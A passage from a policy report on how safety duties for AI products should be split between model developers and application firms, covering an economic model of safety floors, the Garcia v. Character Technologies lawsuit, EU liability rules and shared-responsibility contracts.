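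If the regulator requires a final safety level of 0.40 from the application firm alone, the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The developer now knows that if it contributes nothing, the application firm will have to supply the full 0.40. The developer would then earn half of 0.40, or 0.20. If it contributed 0.25 as before, it would earn half of 0.50, less a cost of 0.0625, or 0.1875. It therefore stops contributing.

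The table applies the same formulas to other rules. The floor of 0.49 and the joint rule in the last row use the levels from Laufer and colleagues' examples.

| Rule | Developer's contribution | Application firm's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Application firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Application firm must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
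| Application firm must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Application firm must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and application firm 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In this example, any floor on the application firm between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, and with a lower floor the developer makes too little money for the change to be worthwhile. A floor above 0.50 raises safety, but the developer contributes only enough to keep the application firm from withdrawing and takes nearly all the profit.

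The joint rule doubles safety and leaves both firms better off than they would be with no rule. Each firm would like both to invest more, but the application firm moves last and would gain by breaking a promise to do so. Regulation prevents this, which may help explain why companies sometimes ask for it.

### What the result depends on

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak safety floor (a minimum safety requirement) on the application firm will make the product less safe whenever the two firms share the revenue and their costs rise with the square of their effort. They expect the proof to extend to costs that rise more steeply. The range of harmful floors is narrower when the application firm gets more of the revenue. In a numerical example with three application firms that covers both performance and safety, two of the three products became less safe.

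These are results about a simplified market, with no data from real firms. Three of the assumptions matter most here.

The basic model assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. This is plausible for a bank choosing a fraud detector, but parents who bought Kumma could not see how its filters worked. If customers can't judge safety, neither firm has much reason to invest in it without regulation, so a minimum safety requirement would displace less voluntary investment.

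It also assumes that one firm's effort can replace the other's. A toymaker can partly make up for a careless developer by adding filters, but it can't remove dangerous knowledge from the weights. Nor can the developer find out that the listener is five years old. Where their work differs, the developer can't simply leave its share to the application firm.

The result also depends on perfect enforcement and a single scale on which everyone can measure safety. Real regulators have neither, and an application firm that expected to escape inspection would not make up for what the developer left undone.

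The result is still a useful warning for the EU, because its rules will be close to the arrangement that can backfire. From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk system built on a model below the systemic-risk threshold will have to meet safety requirements, while the model's developer will mainly have to supply documents. If the standards for high-risk systems turn out to be weak, developers of these smaller models may do less safety work and leave it to their customers.

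### Product liability: *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The EU AI Act assigns duties in advance, whereas under US product liability law an injured person can sue after the harm, and the court decides which firms must pay.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on the company's app, Character.AI. Garcia argued that the app was a defective product because its design encouraged dependence and it had too little protection for children. She also sued Google, where the founders of Character Technologies had worked on the underlying technology before leaving to start the company.

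In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product insofar as the alleged harm came from its design rather than from the ideas expressed in it. Character Technologies had argued that the US constitution protected the chatbot's words as speech. The judge was not yet willing to rule that the words were speech (Hilbert, 2026, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*).

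The claims against Google relied partly on the law of component parts. A firm that supplies a sound component is generally not liable when someone else builds a dangerous product with it. The supplier can be liable if the component itself is defective, or if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and this caused the defect. Conway found that Garcia had plausibly alleged such participation by Google. She also allowed a claim to proceed that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies, including by providing cloud services.

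In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, but did not disclose the terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective or how much Google was to blame, so the 2025 ruling establishes only that such claims can survive an early attempt to dismiss them.

The component rule suits the supply chain in one respect, because a supplier's liability increases with its involvement in the finished product. A developer that helps a toymaker design a talking bear has a chance to learn that children will use it. An ordinary seller of API access may know very little about the product, and a plaintiff would find it harder to hold that seller liable.

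Hilbert would apportion liability more finely, according to how specific each firm's decisions were and how foreseeable the harm was. The model developer would be liable for the model's basic behaviour and known failures, and the firm that deploys it would be liable for choices such as the audience and safeguards. But Hilbert also lists unsolved problems, including how to divide liability when many firms build one system and how to prove fault when a model's workings are opaque. A settlement like the one in Garcia doesn't resolve either problem.

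Lawsuits also require a victim who can identify the cause of the harm. Garcia could point to her son's conversations, whereas an applicant rejected by a hiring tool may never learn that it existed. A government can sometimes sue instead, as California did after the Hugging Face break-in.

The EU is adopting a similar remedy alongside the AI Act. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a defective component made the product dangerous, an injured person can claim the full amount from either the component's maker or the final manufacturer, and the two can then divide the cost between themselves.

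### Shared responsibility by contract

Firms can also divide the work themselves. Cloud providers have long published shared responsibility models, under which the provider typically secures its buildings, machines and basic software, and the customer secures its own data, accounts and applications. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose founding members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, applies this approach to AI in a shared responsibility framework.

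A contract can be much more specific than a statute. For example, a toymaker could agree to tell the model developer who its toy is for, test the toy after every change of model and report failures within a day. In return, the developer could agree to give a month's notice of updates and keep an older version available. Without such terms, each firm may assume that the other is checking the toy's answers.

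But a contract binds only the firms that sign it. The child who talks to the bear is not a party, and neither is a reseller's customer. A large developer can also write terms that leave most of the risk with a small customer, who must accept them or find another supplier. Even when the terms are good, there is no guarantee that anyone checks whether they are followed. Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance and OpenAI's required developers to protect minors, but in both cases outsiders discovered the problem.

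Contracts therefore work better as part of a legal scheme than as a replacement for one. The AI Act uses them this way by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. It also lets the AI Office publish voluntary model terms, which would help small firms that can't afford to negotiate.

### Upstream, downstream or both

The case for placing duties on model developers is that there are few of them and each affects many products. A regulator can supervise a dozen companies more closely than 10,000, and a developer that fixes a flaw in a hosted model fixes it for every customer at once. Only the developer can filter the training data. But the developer doesn't know the circumstances of each use. If it were liable for every harmful answer, it would have to refuse requests that are dangerous only in some settings, including a doctor's question about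 a lethal dose. Laufer and colleagues add that regulating developers alone could give a "free pass" to application firms that profit from risky uses.

Application firms, by contrast, know their users and decide what happens to each answer the model gives. Making them responsible also avoids burdening harmless uses of the same model. But many are small, and they can't inspect or repair the model they depend on. Reed and colleagues point out that users may not know of failures that someone earlier in the chain has already identified. A legal duty to manage a risk does little good if the firm has no way to discover that risk. The developer may also do less once the law makes its customer responsible, according to the backfiring result.

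Joint duties let each firm answer for what it can observe and change. Reed and colleagues favour a version in which the firm carrying out the regulated activity remains primarily responsible, and suppliers share responsibility according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. But each firm can blame the other. If Kumma tells a child where to find knives, the toymaker can blame the model and the developer can blame the missing filter, and a parent or regulator may be unable to tell who is right.

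This is a problem of proof, and the law can reduce it by making one firm liable first. The toymaker is the obvious choice because the parent knows its name and it can stop selling the toy. It should then be able to recover money from a developer that hid a known failure. That requires the developer to keep records and disclose them, so the duty to pass information down the chain is at least as important as the division of blame. For harms that depend on both the model and its use, joint duties seem better than placing the whole duty on either firm.

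It is simpler to give the whole duty to one firm when that firm has everything it needs to fulfill it. For example, the model developer alone should be responsible if its model explains how to make a biological weapon, because no customer's circumstances would make that acceptable in a public product.

### Answers for the model and application layers

1. **What can the firm see?** A model developer knows its model's tested abilities and known failures. An application firm knows its users and purpose, but it depends on the developer for information about the model.
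2. **What can it do?** The developer can retrain or withdraw a hosted model. The application firm can add filters, change models or stop sales. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system will have to correct, disable or recall it if it breaks the rules.
3. **How easily can someone bypass it?** A modifier can remove safeguards while staying far below the one-third line. A supplier may avoid some duties to help its customers by stating that its system is not for high-risk use.
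4. **Who else must cooperate?** Developers must disclose known failures, deployers must report incidents, and national authorities and the AI Office must share what they find when different firms make the model and the product.
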